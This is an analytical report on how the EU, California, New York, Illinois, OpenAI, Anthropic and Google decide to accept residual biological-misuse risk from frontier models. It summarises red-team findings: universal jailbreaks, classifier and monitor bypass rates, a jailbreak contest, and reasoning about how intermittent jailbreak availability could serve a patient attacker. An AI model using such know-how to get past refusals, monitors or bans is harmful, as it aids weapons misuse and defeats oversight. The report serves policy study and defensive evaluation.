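The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form, unless the only other source is another foundation model. The developer of the pathogen model therefore couldn't claim this exclusion by pointing to a competitor's chatbot that gives the same answers. This baseline is firmer than the one in several companies' own marginal-risk clauses.

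A developer's duty to comply with its own framework makes precise promises riskier than vague ones. If xAI released a model that answered 6 per cent of restricted requests while its 2025 limit of 5 per cent applied, the breach would be easy to prove. It would be much harder to prove that Google had released a model whose risk was not "acceptable". The law could therefore discourage developers from setting the numerical limits that would make acceptance decisions easier to check.

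The effect may be small, because the penalties are low. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) gives the maximum in California as $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company large enough to need a framework. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could apparently relax a standard, release a model a week later and explain the change afterwards.

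#### New York's abandoned ban

New York came close to setting a legal standard for acceptance. The original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. An early draft published by the New York State Senate also required safeguards to prevent such a risk.

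Hochul had signed the Act on condition that legislators amend it, and the version she approved on 27 March 2026 dropped both the ban and a requirement for annual independent audits. The final text, also published by the New York State Senate, repeats almost word for word California's rule on reviewing mitigations. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including when a developer breaks its own framework.

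Under the original Act, a court could have decided that releasing the pathogen model was unreasonable even if the developer had followed its own policy perfectly. A developer that follows a lax policy and describes it honestly faces little legal risk under the final version. But New York gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write rules, including rules for additional disclosure, which it could perhaps use to make companies publish which residual risks they accepted and who accepted them.

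#### Audits in Illinois

Illinois adopted the audit requirement that New York had dropped. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The law follows California's model, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, and from 2028 large developers must publish and implement a safety framework. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the law's maximum penalties are the same as New York's.

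The audits check compliance. If OpenAI had built the pathogen model, an auditor could check whether its Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the safeguards and recorded a finding. The auditor could do this without considering whether the remaining risk was too high. A framework with specific limits would give the auditor more to test.

| | Who sets the acceptable level? | Is there a rule against proceeding? | What outside check is there? | When does it apply? |
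|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | The developer, which must justify it | Yes, if the risk fails the developer's own criteria | The AI Office receives the reasons; the Commission can enforce the AI Act | Act's duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Nobody has to; disclosure only | Only if the developer's framework contains one | Penalties for breaking the framework | Since January 2026 |
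| New York RAISE Act | Nobody has to; disclosure only | Only if the developer's framework contains one | Penalties, and an office that can require more disclosure | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody has to; disclosure only | Only if the developer's framework contains one | Penalties and an annual independent audit | From January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard because the leading developers operate in all three states. In March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws, but Cooley noted that they stay in force until Congress or the courts act. Enforcement is at an early stage. In 2026 only the Commission and California could act against a developer under these rules, and the Commission could do so only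 in the last five months of the year.

### Whether regulators should set the level

Some legislators still want the state to set a minimum standard. New York's *Senate Bill S10456* (2026), which Senator Gounardes introduced in May, would require the new office to write standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028. The standards would have to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", and the office would review them every year. The bill went to a Senate committee.

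The main argument for such a standard is that developers profit from a release while outsiders bear most of the harm, so a developer left to choose its own limit may set it too high.

According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, California chose to start with transparency and gather evidence before regulating further, to avoid freezing an economically important technology. Regulators may also lack the staff to do more. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, warning that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier. An office in that position could announce a limit but would struggle to tell whether a company had met it.

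The case for waiting to set a single numerical limit is strong, because a company could meet almost any limit by assuming fewer attackers. The case for waiting to adopt a general legal standard is much weaker, because a ban on "unreasonable" risk needs no agreed number and courts already apply similar standards to drivers. Under such a ban, however, a developer might learn only after a disaster that its decision had been unreasonable. Minimum standards like those proposed in New York would reduce this problem, because companies would know the minimum requirements in advance.

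The AI Office could also take steps towards a limit. It is entitled to see the acceptance criteria of every developer that signs the Code, so it can check whether one company accepts ten times as much biological risk as another. It could ask the first company to explain the difference, and it could publish the range of risk that developers accept without naming them. But it can compare the criteria only if they are expressed in comparable terms, and the Code still lets developers describe a risk as "moderate".

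## OpenAI's judgments on biological safeguards

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and carry out long research tasks. It was the first model the company treated as High in biology, the level for models that might give a novice meaningful help with a known threat. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) therefore had to decide whether safeguards that testers had already broken several times met the framework's "sufficiently minimize" standard.

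### Why OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High

OpenAI applied the High safeguards to ChatGPT agent as a precaution, although it had no firm evidence that the agent had crossed the High threshold. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), earlier models were already close to the threshold, and a series of small improvements could take a model past it without any single step looking important.

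The tests gave mixed results. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, found the agent roughly level with OpenAI's earlier model o3, except on tasks that required finding and combining many sources, where it did better. Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts spent three to five hours each with a version trained not to refuse. They thought it could cut days of research to minutes, especially for people with laboratory experience. It also made mistakes that could delay a semi-experienced person by months. Fortune (2025) quoted a statement that an "unmitigated" agent could offer advice "closer to a subject matter expert".

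NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, called the High classification a "significant step" in *Risky Business*. AI Lab Watch was less impressed, and its post *ChatGPT Agent*, written the week after the launch, described the agent's results on OpenAI's tests as similar to those of models like o3. If so, OpenAI had already released a model with nearly the same biological ability without first having to find that High safeguards were in place. The precaution was sensible, but OpenAI applied it at a somewhat arbitrary point in a gradual rise in ability.

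### The safeguard layers

OpenAI planned mainly for a novice trying to make or obtain a known pathogen or toxin, but also for an expert trying to modify one. In either case, it expected the attacker to need the model's help repeatedly over weeks or months, and designed the safeguards around that expectation.

OpenAI's first safeguard was to train the model to refuse all help with weapons and to withhold detailed, practical help on dual-use topics, which have both medical uses and uses in an attack. On prompts from red-team members with relevant doctorates, the agent responded safely 87.9 per cent of the time, compared with 77.9 per cent for o4-mini, an earlier model that OpenAI did not treat as High.

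A two-stage monitor checked all of the agent's traffic, including its use of tools. A fast classifier caught 96 per cent of biology-related content, and a slower reasoning model then assessed whether the answer was safe to show the user. In a deliberately difficult test, the reasoning model caught 83.8 per cent of the dangerous content, and about a third of what it flagged was acceptable. OpenAI had chosen to block some legitimate work to catch more misuse.

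Software and human reviewers also looked for users trying to create a biological threat. OpenAI could ban them and, in extreme cases, report them to the police. A separate team was responsible for fixing jailbreaks found through social media, live traffic or a bounty programme for outside researchers.

### What the testers found

OpenAI recruited 16 experienced red-team members, all with doctorates relevant to biosafety, and gave them a version of the agent with early versions of the monitors. Each chose a scoring guide based on a route to a biological weapon and tried to score as highly as possible. They submitted 110 sets of conversations that they considered unsafe and another 69 that they thought were worth reviewing, including 25 submitted to report that the agent had refused too much.

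Of these 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. Before launch, the company either fixed the problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 16 it fixed, though only a fix would have lowered the risk.

FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind the AI Security Leaderboard, tested the agent for 40 hours over two weeks. It found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some but not all of the layers. It warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. Even so, it judged the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

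The UK AI Security Institute found the most serious weaknesses. OpenAI gave its testers information that ordinary attackers lack, including the text of its policies and the reasoning of its monitors. The testers found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the agent, over four rounds of attack and repair that began on o3 with older safeguards. OpenAI patched all seven. When it published the card, it still planned to send the institute the updated system for further testing, so the published evidence that the patches held came only from OpenAI.

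Another test measured whether novices could get useful help from ChatGPT agent with its safeguards on. Contractors with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology took two one-hour quizzes on producing dangerous agents, one using ordinary internet search and one using ChatGPT agent.

| Quiz subject | Average score without the agent | Average score with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin, a plant toxin | 44.7% | 50.5% |
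| Anthrax | 37.8% | 36.9% |

The results are decent evidence against a large effect on such a quiz, which is all OpenAI designed the study to detect. They are weak evidence about a determined novice, because an hour is much shorter than the weeks or months of persistence in OpenAI's own threat model.

OpenAI also tested its bans by sending two days of red-team traffic through its enforcement process. The process flagged every active tester for human review, and staff banned the accounts. The result is encouraging, but testers who attack a model all day are easier to detect than a user who asks only a few careful questions.

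### The finding and the reasons for it

An internal Safeguards Report informed the finding by OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) that "these safeguards sufficiently minimize the associated risks". The public system card summarises that report and omits details that could help attackers.

One claim that OpenAI based on the safeguards was very strong: users "cannot cause severe harm via the pathways described in our threat model". Its explanation of the finding is more modest. There OpenAI acknowledges that someone might discover an unknown universal jailbreak after launch. It considers this risk sufficiently minimised for three main reasons:

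- such a jailbreak would be hard to find;
- users who looked for dangerous content might lose their accounts;
- the company expected to learn of publicly discovered jailbreaks and respond to them.

The third reason applies only to jailbreaks that become public. The monitors would have to catch an attacker who found a jailbreak and kept it private, even though the jailbreak was built to avoid them.

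OpenAI also lists four smaller risks. Experts disagree about which dual-use content is dangerous, so OpenAI's policy may let some of it through. Users might briefly see forbidden material in a summary of the agent's work before the monitor blocks the final answer. A planned programme to give vetted laboratories fuller answers would depend on those laboratories' security. Finally, someone could collect harmless-looking pieces of information over many sessions and combine them.

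OpenAI calls the risk from combining pieces low and cites the novice quizzes as evidence. This is the weakest step in its reasoning, because a one-hour quiz can't show what a person could assemble over two months.

### GPT-5 and the open-weight exception

In August 2025 OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology on the same precautionary grounds and in almost the same words. It had improved GPT-5 for writing, coding and health, three of ChatGPT's most common uses, so the model probably reached many more people than the agent had. More users would probably make more attempts at misuse, so equally good safeguards would leave more total risk.

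That month OpenAI also released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. The agent's safeguards would have been almost useless for these models, because users can remove them and OpenAI has no accounts to ban.

OpenAI therefore had to assess how dangerous the model could become if attackers modified it. It simulated such an attack by fine-tuning the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviewed the tests and concluded that even this version did not reach the High threshold. That conclusion was about the model's capability and did not depend on any safeguard being sufficient.

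OpenAI's judgment depends on the company having attacked its own model at least as well as anyone else will. OpenAI has more computing power and expertise than most attackers, which makes the test persuasive for 2025. But attackers can keep the weights and apply better training methods years later, and OpenAI can't withdraw the copies if its judgment proves wrong.

OpenAI also faced different pressures in the two decisions. With ChatGPT agent, it could resolve its doubts by classifying the model as High and accepting some unnecessary refusals. Classifying gpt-oss as High over a similar doubt would have required safeguards that still work after the model is downloaded, and OpenAI could hardly have released it. A borderline test result is therefore a much greater obstacle to release for an open model, which gives the developer a reason to interpret it favourably.

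### How the reasoning changed by GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its cyber abilities caused most of the concern, but the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also treats it as High in biology. Astra passed OpenAI's indicative thresholds on three of four tests of laboratory knowledge when the company counted refusals as correct answers to avoid underestimating the model. OpenAI thinks two of those tests may have become too easy to be informative.

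Astra stayed below the thresholds on four tests for Critical capability in biology, which means the ability to help experts develop new threats or to make a threat without human help. OpenAI therefore did not have to halt development, which its framework prescribes at that level. OpenAI says three of the thresholds are hard to set. It chose them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and for one it also used a data-based comparison.

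OpenAI has become more candid in its argument for accepting the remaining biological risk. In 2025 it claimed that users could not cause severe harm by the routes it had studied. It now writes that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, and that it aims to make them hard to find. The newer claim is weaker but easier to believe, since the UK institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. OpenAI is also "less concerned" about a single answer that gets past one layer of safeguards, because it assumes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help with many steps. Refusals, blocks and bans are meant to create "meaningful friction".

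The safeguards had also changed. OpenAI trained Astra's refusals separately from its classifiers to make them less likely to share blind spots, which partly addresses FAR.AI's warning. For higher-risk uses, a new kind of classifier monitors the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while a second check runs. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the model can apply a stricter refusal rule to users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

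Astra itself is far harder to jailbreak than its predecessors. OpenAI tested several models with the production classifiers switched off, using a fixed set of attacks that other AI models had written to beat OpenAI's earlier releases.

| Model | Severe biological attacks resisted |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 81.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 73.0% |

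The comparison exaggerates the older models' weakness, because the attacks were designed to defeat them. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol's protection against attacks like these came almost entirely from the outer layers.

SecureBio found that Astra, with safeguards on, refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's own test of severe requests, Astra responded safely 99.8 per cent of the time, even without the outer layers. The gap is partly due to the tests using different questions, and may also reflect different views of what is dangerous. In 2025, OpenAI had identified disagreement over what is dangerous as a remaining risk. SecureBio has also noted that answers other than refusals vary in risk, so the 17.1 per cent of requests that Astra did not refuse is not the share of attacks that would succeed.

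Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. This is useful evidence, but the card describes those criteria mainly in terms of a cyberattack benchmark. It gives no biology figures comparable to the 179 submissions and seven universal attacks that made the 2025 card unusually informative.

On 22 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, cheaper models that it also treats as High in biology. It used the safeguards it had designed for GPT-5.6 and found them sufficient for these models too. The table below lists the determinations in which the evidence or reasoning changed.

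| Model and date | Evidence on safeguards | Weakness admitted | Finding | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 16 of 179 submissions exceeded internal thresholds; the UK institute found seven universal attacks, since patched | Unknown universal jailbreaks may emerge | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks" | SAG made the finding |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | None needed; hostile fine-tuning did not produce High capability | Users can remove the safeguards | Below High | SAG reviewed the tests |
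| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Resisted 98.2% of severe attacks in a fixed set; refused 82.9% of SecureBio's harmful requests | Some universal jailbreaks probably exist | Safeguards "sufficient for Astra's public launch" | SAG recommended; leadership determined |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, September 2026 | Resisted 81.3% and 73.0% of the same attacks | Some of Luna's scores may reflect excessive refusals | Safeguards "sufficient" for public launch | SAG recommended; leadership determined |

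OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for both Luna and Astra, although about 27 per cent of the severe attacks succeeded against Luna and about 2 per cent against Astra. Both judgments could be right, since Luna has less knowledge of biology and both models have outer layers of safeguards. But an outsider can't tell how much worse the results would have to be before OpenAI called the safeguards insufficient.

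### Whether detection and bans make a jailbreak tolerable

OpenAI's best argument is that an attacker has to get past every layer many times without attracting attention. The 2025 test results illustrate this roughly, on the unrealistic assumptions that they describe real attacks and that the layers fail independently. The model gives an unsafe answer to 12.1 per cent of expert attacks, and the two-stage monitor misses about 20 per cent of those answers, so about 2.4 per cent of attempts succeed.

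The novice in the earlier example, who needs 300 answers, would have to make about 12,700 attempts, and the monitor would block more than 1,200 unsafe answers. An account with that record should be easy to find and ban.

Now suppose the novice has a jailbreak that always defeats the model's refusals but doesn't affect the monitor. They would need far fewer attempts, about 1,500, but the monitor would still block more than 1,200 of them, so the risk of a ban would hardly fall. OpenAI is therefore right not to treat every bypass of a single layer as a reason to withdraw a model.

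The argument fails for a jailbreak that defeats both the model and the monitor. All 300 requests would succeed, leaving only the slower review of accounts, which may rely on some of the same signals. This is why the UK institute's seven universal attacks matter more than the 16 high-scoring submissions, and why OpenAI concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks.

Bans also have to come quickly enough and keep attackers out. If an attack takes two months to prepare, a ban in the first week probably stops it, unless the attacker opens another account. OpenAI says it has measures to stop banned users from returning, but it published no test of them for ChatGPT agent. It also did not say how long it usually takes to ban a user or how quickly it aims to patch a universal jailbreak. Clymer's model, discussed earlier, requires estimates of these delays to calculate the remaining risk. Without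 them, readers cannot tell whether bans help enough.

### The five questions applied

OpenAI is clearest about which risk it accepted. The ChatGPT agent card names the type of attacker, the kind of threat and the expected route, and treats theft of the model's weights separately. For Astra, the company studied three detailed scenarios with different pathogens and attackers. It did not publish them because they could help an attacker, but it showed them to selected outside experts.

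Neither card states how much risk remains. They report refusal rates, test scores and counts of jailbreaks, but not the probability of an attack, even as a range. OpenAI describes the danger at the High level as an increase in the "likelihood and frequency" of attacks by non-state groups, which it could try to estimate. Its internal Safeguards Reports may contain such an estimate.

The Astra card's criterion for accepting risk is no more precise than its predecessor's, since both rely on sufficiency, which the framework doesn't define. The Astra card is clearer about who has the authority to accept risk, because it separates SAG's recommendation from the leadership's determination, but it still doesn't name the person who accepted the risk.

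Outsiders have criticised how much of this the public has to take on trust. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* complained that OpenAI hadn't said whether it met its own High standard for security, and called any such claim "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) cited the publication Transformer's view that humanity is "relying on the good graces of AI companies". OpenAI gave a government institute unusually deep access and published embarrassing results, which is a fair answer to this criticism for the jailbreak tests. It does little to address concerns about the security of the weights, because the card describes types of control but reports no test results for them.

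The findings have no expiry date, but in 2025 OpenAI promised to revisit its assumptions if conditions changed, for example if international tensions rose or laboratory services became easier to buy. A newly discovered universal jailbreak goes to the team that patches it, and neither card requires SAG to reconsider its finding while the patch is pending.

New products raise the same difficulty. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that run on Astra and can work for long periods without supervision. OpenAI describes them as built on existing capabilities, so Astra's biological finding apparently applies to them too. That may be justified, but OpenAI expects a biological attacker to need persistence. If the finding had listed longer unsupervised work as a reason for review, the question would have gone back to SAG before the launch.

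## How Anthropic and Google accepted remaining biological misuse risk

Anthropic faced much the same decision over Claude Opus 4 two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT agent. Anthropic released Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, without having established that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so its policy required it to treat the model as having reached the threshold for ASL-3 safeguards.

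Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the public version of a longer internal document, contains the safeguard determination. It is more explicit than OpenAI's system cards about which attackers might get past the safeguards, and it includes a forecast of how often a working jailbreak would be available to the public.

### What the safeguards had to achieve

Anthropic divided the ASL-3 Deployment Standard's requirement for "robust" protections into seven criteria, none of which contains a number. They include red-teaming, fast repair of jailbreaks and equal protection on partners' systems. For red-teaming, Anthropic had to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to be able to consistently get information that would make them far more dangerous than they could become with other tools.

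Anthropic explains that it could not set a numerical limit on acceptable risk because no real-world statistics exist from which to estimate the risk of AI-assisted attacks. Instead, it adopted a two-part test that required it to identify the most likely ways a model could help someone obtain and use biological weapons, then put significant obstacles in the way. It rejected stricter interpretations that would have required it to block every route to harm or make its safeguards completely effective, because it thought the burden would be disproportionate.

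No developer could have met the strictest interpretation, so Anthropic had to narrow the standard somehow. But it published its interpretation in the same document that declared the standard met, when it already knew what its safeguards could do.

Anthropic focused mainly on a novice who asks dozens of questions over weeks or months. That person would need a "highly effective" universal jailbreak, one that doesn't make the answers much worse. When Anthropic announced the safeguards, it said they did not aim to stop jailbreaks that work only on some questions, or to withhold single facts that anyone can look up. It also provisionally set aside the case of a novice who gets a complete plan in a short session and carries it out alone. It thought long-running advice would be far more useful to an attacker, but it had no confident view of how likely the short-session case was.

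The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers trained to block a narrow range of dangerous content. Anthropic's finding covered all four kinds of weapon, but Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that the classifiers at first covered only biological ones. Someone seeking help with a chemical weapon would have faced mainly the older defences, such as refusal training.

### How hard the classifiers were to break

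In a public contest, people tried to get past an earlier set of classifiers and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got an answer to the first question, only four got answers to all eight. According to Anthropic, each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50.

The contest is good evidence that finding a universal jailbreak took skill and patience, but weaker evidence about Opus 4, because the questions concerned chemistry and Anthropic planned to deploy smaller classifiers, tuned to block fewer harmless requests. Anthropic partly addressed this by testing its release candidate on attacks from its bounty programme. The candidate blocked 98.3 per cent of them, against 93.1 per cent for an earlier system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. But those attacks were already known, and a determined attacker would look for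 new ones.

Anthropic also argues that jailbreaks usually make the model's answers worse. In the contest, jailbroken answers to the eight questions scored about 4.8 points on average, against 7.0 for a version of the model without safeguards. But Anthropic admits that contestants had a reason to stop improving an answer as soon as it passed. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored higher than the unprotected model's. The UK AI Security Institute's later jailbreaks barely reduced the accuracy of the answers.

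Anthropic tested the same claim more directly in a small trial. It gave 24 people with scientific training but no background in biology up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet-only group, even though it got an extra day because of technical problems. The group using the model without safeguards did significantly better than both.

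So this jailbreak was probably of little use to a novice. But with only eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Anthropic also warns that the result doesn't apply to all jailbreaks.

### The forecast of one day in five to ten

Anthropic expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would "generally be available for 1 day out of 5–10, or less", which is at most 37 to 73 days a year. This is one of the few figures in any developer's determination that describes how often safeguards will fail once a model is in use.

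The forecast depends on Anthropic learning of a jailbreak quickly and fixing it. The company paid outside researchers up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, or about $520 an hour for one that took 50 hours to find. It also hired firms to watch public forums and black markets. When it tested its repair method by training a classifier on variations of earlier attacks, the success rate of later attacks fell from 11 to 0.53 per cent. Building a new classifier took less than an hour, although deploying it could take days. Anthropic allowed weeks or months for attacks that exposed a fundamental weakness.

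The protection implied by the forecast depends on how a novice would use a jailbreak. Suppose that, in a repeating cycle, one works for five days and then none works for 45, so that one is available one day in ten. A novice on a 60-day project would always encounter at least one working period. Five days of access would help only a little if they needed advice each time an experiment failed, but if they could save up a few dozen questions and ask them all at once, the safeguards would only delay them. Anthropic's reasoning relies on novices needing continuing advice, which is plausible for laboratory work, but its trial did not test that.

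The forecast also doesn't set a limit on jailbreak availability. Under the deployment standard, Anthropic was supposed to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was "operating within the accepted risk range". It named what it would watch, including jailbreaks, leaked credentials and black-market sales, but not how many days of jailbreak availability would be too many. If jailbreaks were available far more often than it expected, it said it would "consider costly remediations".

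Anthropic describes six other routes to sustained help and calls each of them unlikely. An attacker might:

- find a private jailbreak;
- get one from somebody else, for instance on the black market;
- misuse an exemption meant for a trusted customer;
- steal the model's weights;
- use a copy that another thief had shared;
- piece together an answer from harmless-looking questions.

It does not estimate the chance that at least one of them works. If each had a hypothetical 5 per cent chance of working, independent of the others, that chance would be about 26 per cent.

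### Thieves outside the security standard

The biological determination also depended on the security of the model's weights. The ASL-3 Security Standard covered criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, most employees and untargeted attacks by states. Anthropic excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with comparable resources, insiders working for a state, and "sophisticated" insiders.

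The word "sophisticated" is misleading because it refers to access, not skill. It covers anyone inside the company who has standing access to the systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. The standard therefore excluded the people best placed to copy the weights. Anthropic did require these employees to give a reason and get a second person's approval before accessing the weights, and it had begun to limit how fast data could leave its secure systems, so that it would have time to notice a theft. But meeting the standard doesn't imply that these controls would stop such an insider.

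Anthropic justified excluding state programmes and the best-resourced groups by arguing that the model would not make them meaningfully more dangerous. This reasoning makes sense for a state that already employs weapons scientists and wants the model for itself, but it doesn't address a thief who passes the weights on to less capable people. Anthropic judged that unlikely, partly because it expected to notice the shared copy and get it shut down. Containing the model would be difficult once people had downloaded it.

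### Known and novel weapons in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic concluded that implementing ASL-3 had proved feasible. Version 3.0 of its policy, from February, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which its system cards call CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 concerns helping people with basic technical training make existing kinds of weapons, and CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could cause far more damage than COVID-19.

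Anthropic promises to keep protections of ASL-3 strength for models at CB-1. It also recommends, as an industry-wide standard, that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". This standard is closer to an acceptance criterion than "robust" was, because it concerns the harm itself. Anthropic expects to meet it continuously but does not guarantee that it will.

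In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached the CB-1 threshold but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and wrote that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

These statements look contradictory, but the difference comes from a change in the wording of CB-2. Safeguards can't explain it, because CB-2 is a capability threshold. In February the threshold was the ability to "significantly help threat actors", with "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as the example. Anthropic revised it on 26 May, two weeks before publishing the card. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, describes the new test as whether a model could functionally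 replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

Suppose a government laboratory with 20 virologists used the unprotected model to check designs and diagnose failed experiments, and finished a weapon in two years instead of four. This would be significant help to a well-resourced group, but the model would not cross CB-2 as revised if the laboratory still needed its own leading specialist for the hardest steps. Under the February wording, the model would come much closer to crossing the threshold, and the main remaining question would be whether the weapon was destructive enough to count.

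ConductAtlas notes that Anthropic calls the change a clarification, and Anthropic says it made the revision to track the threat better. A good argument for the new test is that few people can design a novel pathogen, so a model that could replace them would greatly increase the number of groups able to try. But a model that only speeds up groups with their own experts also adds risk, and that risk has counted for less in Anthropic's threshold since May. The timing makes it hard for outsiders to know whether Mythos 5 would have crossed CB-2 as written in February.

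The finding probably affected the product less than it seems. In version 3.0, Anthropic planned to respond to CB-2 mainly by extending ASL-3-strength protections to more uses. It did something similar for Fable 5 without finding that the model had crossed the threshold. According to the security company SOCRadar, Anthropic widened its biology and chemistry controls beyond a narrow set of weapons questions because it was concerned about well-resourced actors. Questions that Fable 5 blocks go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

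The finding matters more for security. Anthropic had left well-resourced thieves out of the ASL-3 standard because the model would be of little use to them. Anthropic says this is no longer true of Mythos 5, since stolen weights come without safeguards. In version 3.0, it recommended that the industry protect CB-2 models at roughly level 4 of the RAND scale, but did not commit to doing so alone. A state that stole Mythos 5 would get significant help whether or not the model had crossed CB-2, so the argument for stronger security doesn't depend on that finding.

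Anthropic has since reached the same conclusion about other models. In July it treated Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2, an easier judgment because it found the model no more capable overall than Fable 5. It also found that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the specialised expertise. MCNAIR reviewed that determination and pointed out that it depended on evaluations that need a lot of human work. As far as the reviewers knew, the newest automated test for CB-2 was an RNA design task that Anthropic had introduced in May with Opus 4.8. Trials with human experts are more realistic than automated tests, but they are slow, and outsiders can't easily repeat them.

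### How Google's rules apply to a biological model

Google has one critical threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it helps "low to medium resourced actors" enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google measures this help in "reference scenarios" that its framework does not describe. The tracked level below the threshold concerns the same actors.

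Google requires a residual risk assessment only for a model that has reached one of these levels, and at the critical level it also requires a safety case. The relevance of Gray Swan's 6.2 per cent figure for breaking Gemini 4 Neon's biological safeguards therefore depends on the model's classification. Under Google's rules, such a figure would have no bearing on acceptance for a model below both levels. For a model that had reached either level, it would be evidence against release, although Google could weigh it against a limited deployment or competitors' weaker safeguards.

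Google handles borderline models differently from Anthropic. It sets an alert threshold to warn that a model may soon reach the critical level. When a model sets off the alert, staff analyse how close it is to that level. If they conclude that it is still far away and its risk is acceptable, they may move the alert threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company, when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, to assume that it had, which is why it applied safeguards to Opus 4. Google's approach avoids unnecessary restrictions if its analysts are right, but they have to resolve any doubt about the model themselves, often under pressure to meet a launch date.

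Google can also accept weaker mitigations if people have rarely tried to misuse models at that capability level. For biological weapons, a lack of past attempts is weak evidence that the risk is low, just as the space shuttle's safe landings were weak evidence that foam loss was harmless.

Google recommends security level 2+ because the actors who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be skilled thieves. Anthropic excluded states for similar reasons, and both arguments are weaker if a capable thief shares the weights. Google's level does include measures against insiders, such as background checks and dedicated insider-risk teams.

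### The two approaches compared

| | Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Google's rules, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which risk remains? | Novices with temporary or private jailbreaks; theft by states and well-placed insiders | Help to low- and medium-resourced actors that gets past the mitigations |
| How large is it? | No probability of harm; public jailbreaks available at most about one day in five | Test results and expert estimates; no figure required |
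| What is the standard? | Significant obstacles on the most likely routes to harm | Increase in likelihood of harm reduced "to an acceptable level" |
| Who accepts it? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An unnamed "governance function" |
| What reopens the decision? | A material change in the threats or safeguards; a yearly review | Material updates to the safety case, for example after an incident |

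Anthropic's decision is easier to criticise because it is more specific. An outsider could count the days on which a public jailbreak worked and compare the total with the forecast, or ask why a particular insider was out of scope. Google's rules require staff to produce much of the same analysis but don't require Google to publish it. Google aims to inform governments if a model at the critical level poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. A model whose risk Google had accepted would presumably not meet that description, so this rule alone would not lead Google to share the model's safety case with anyone outside the company.

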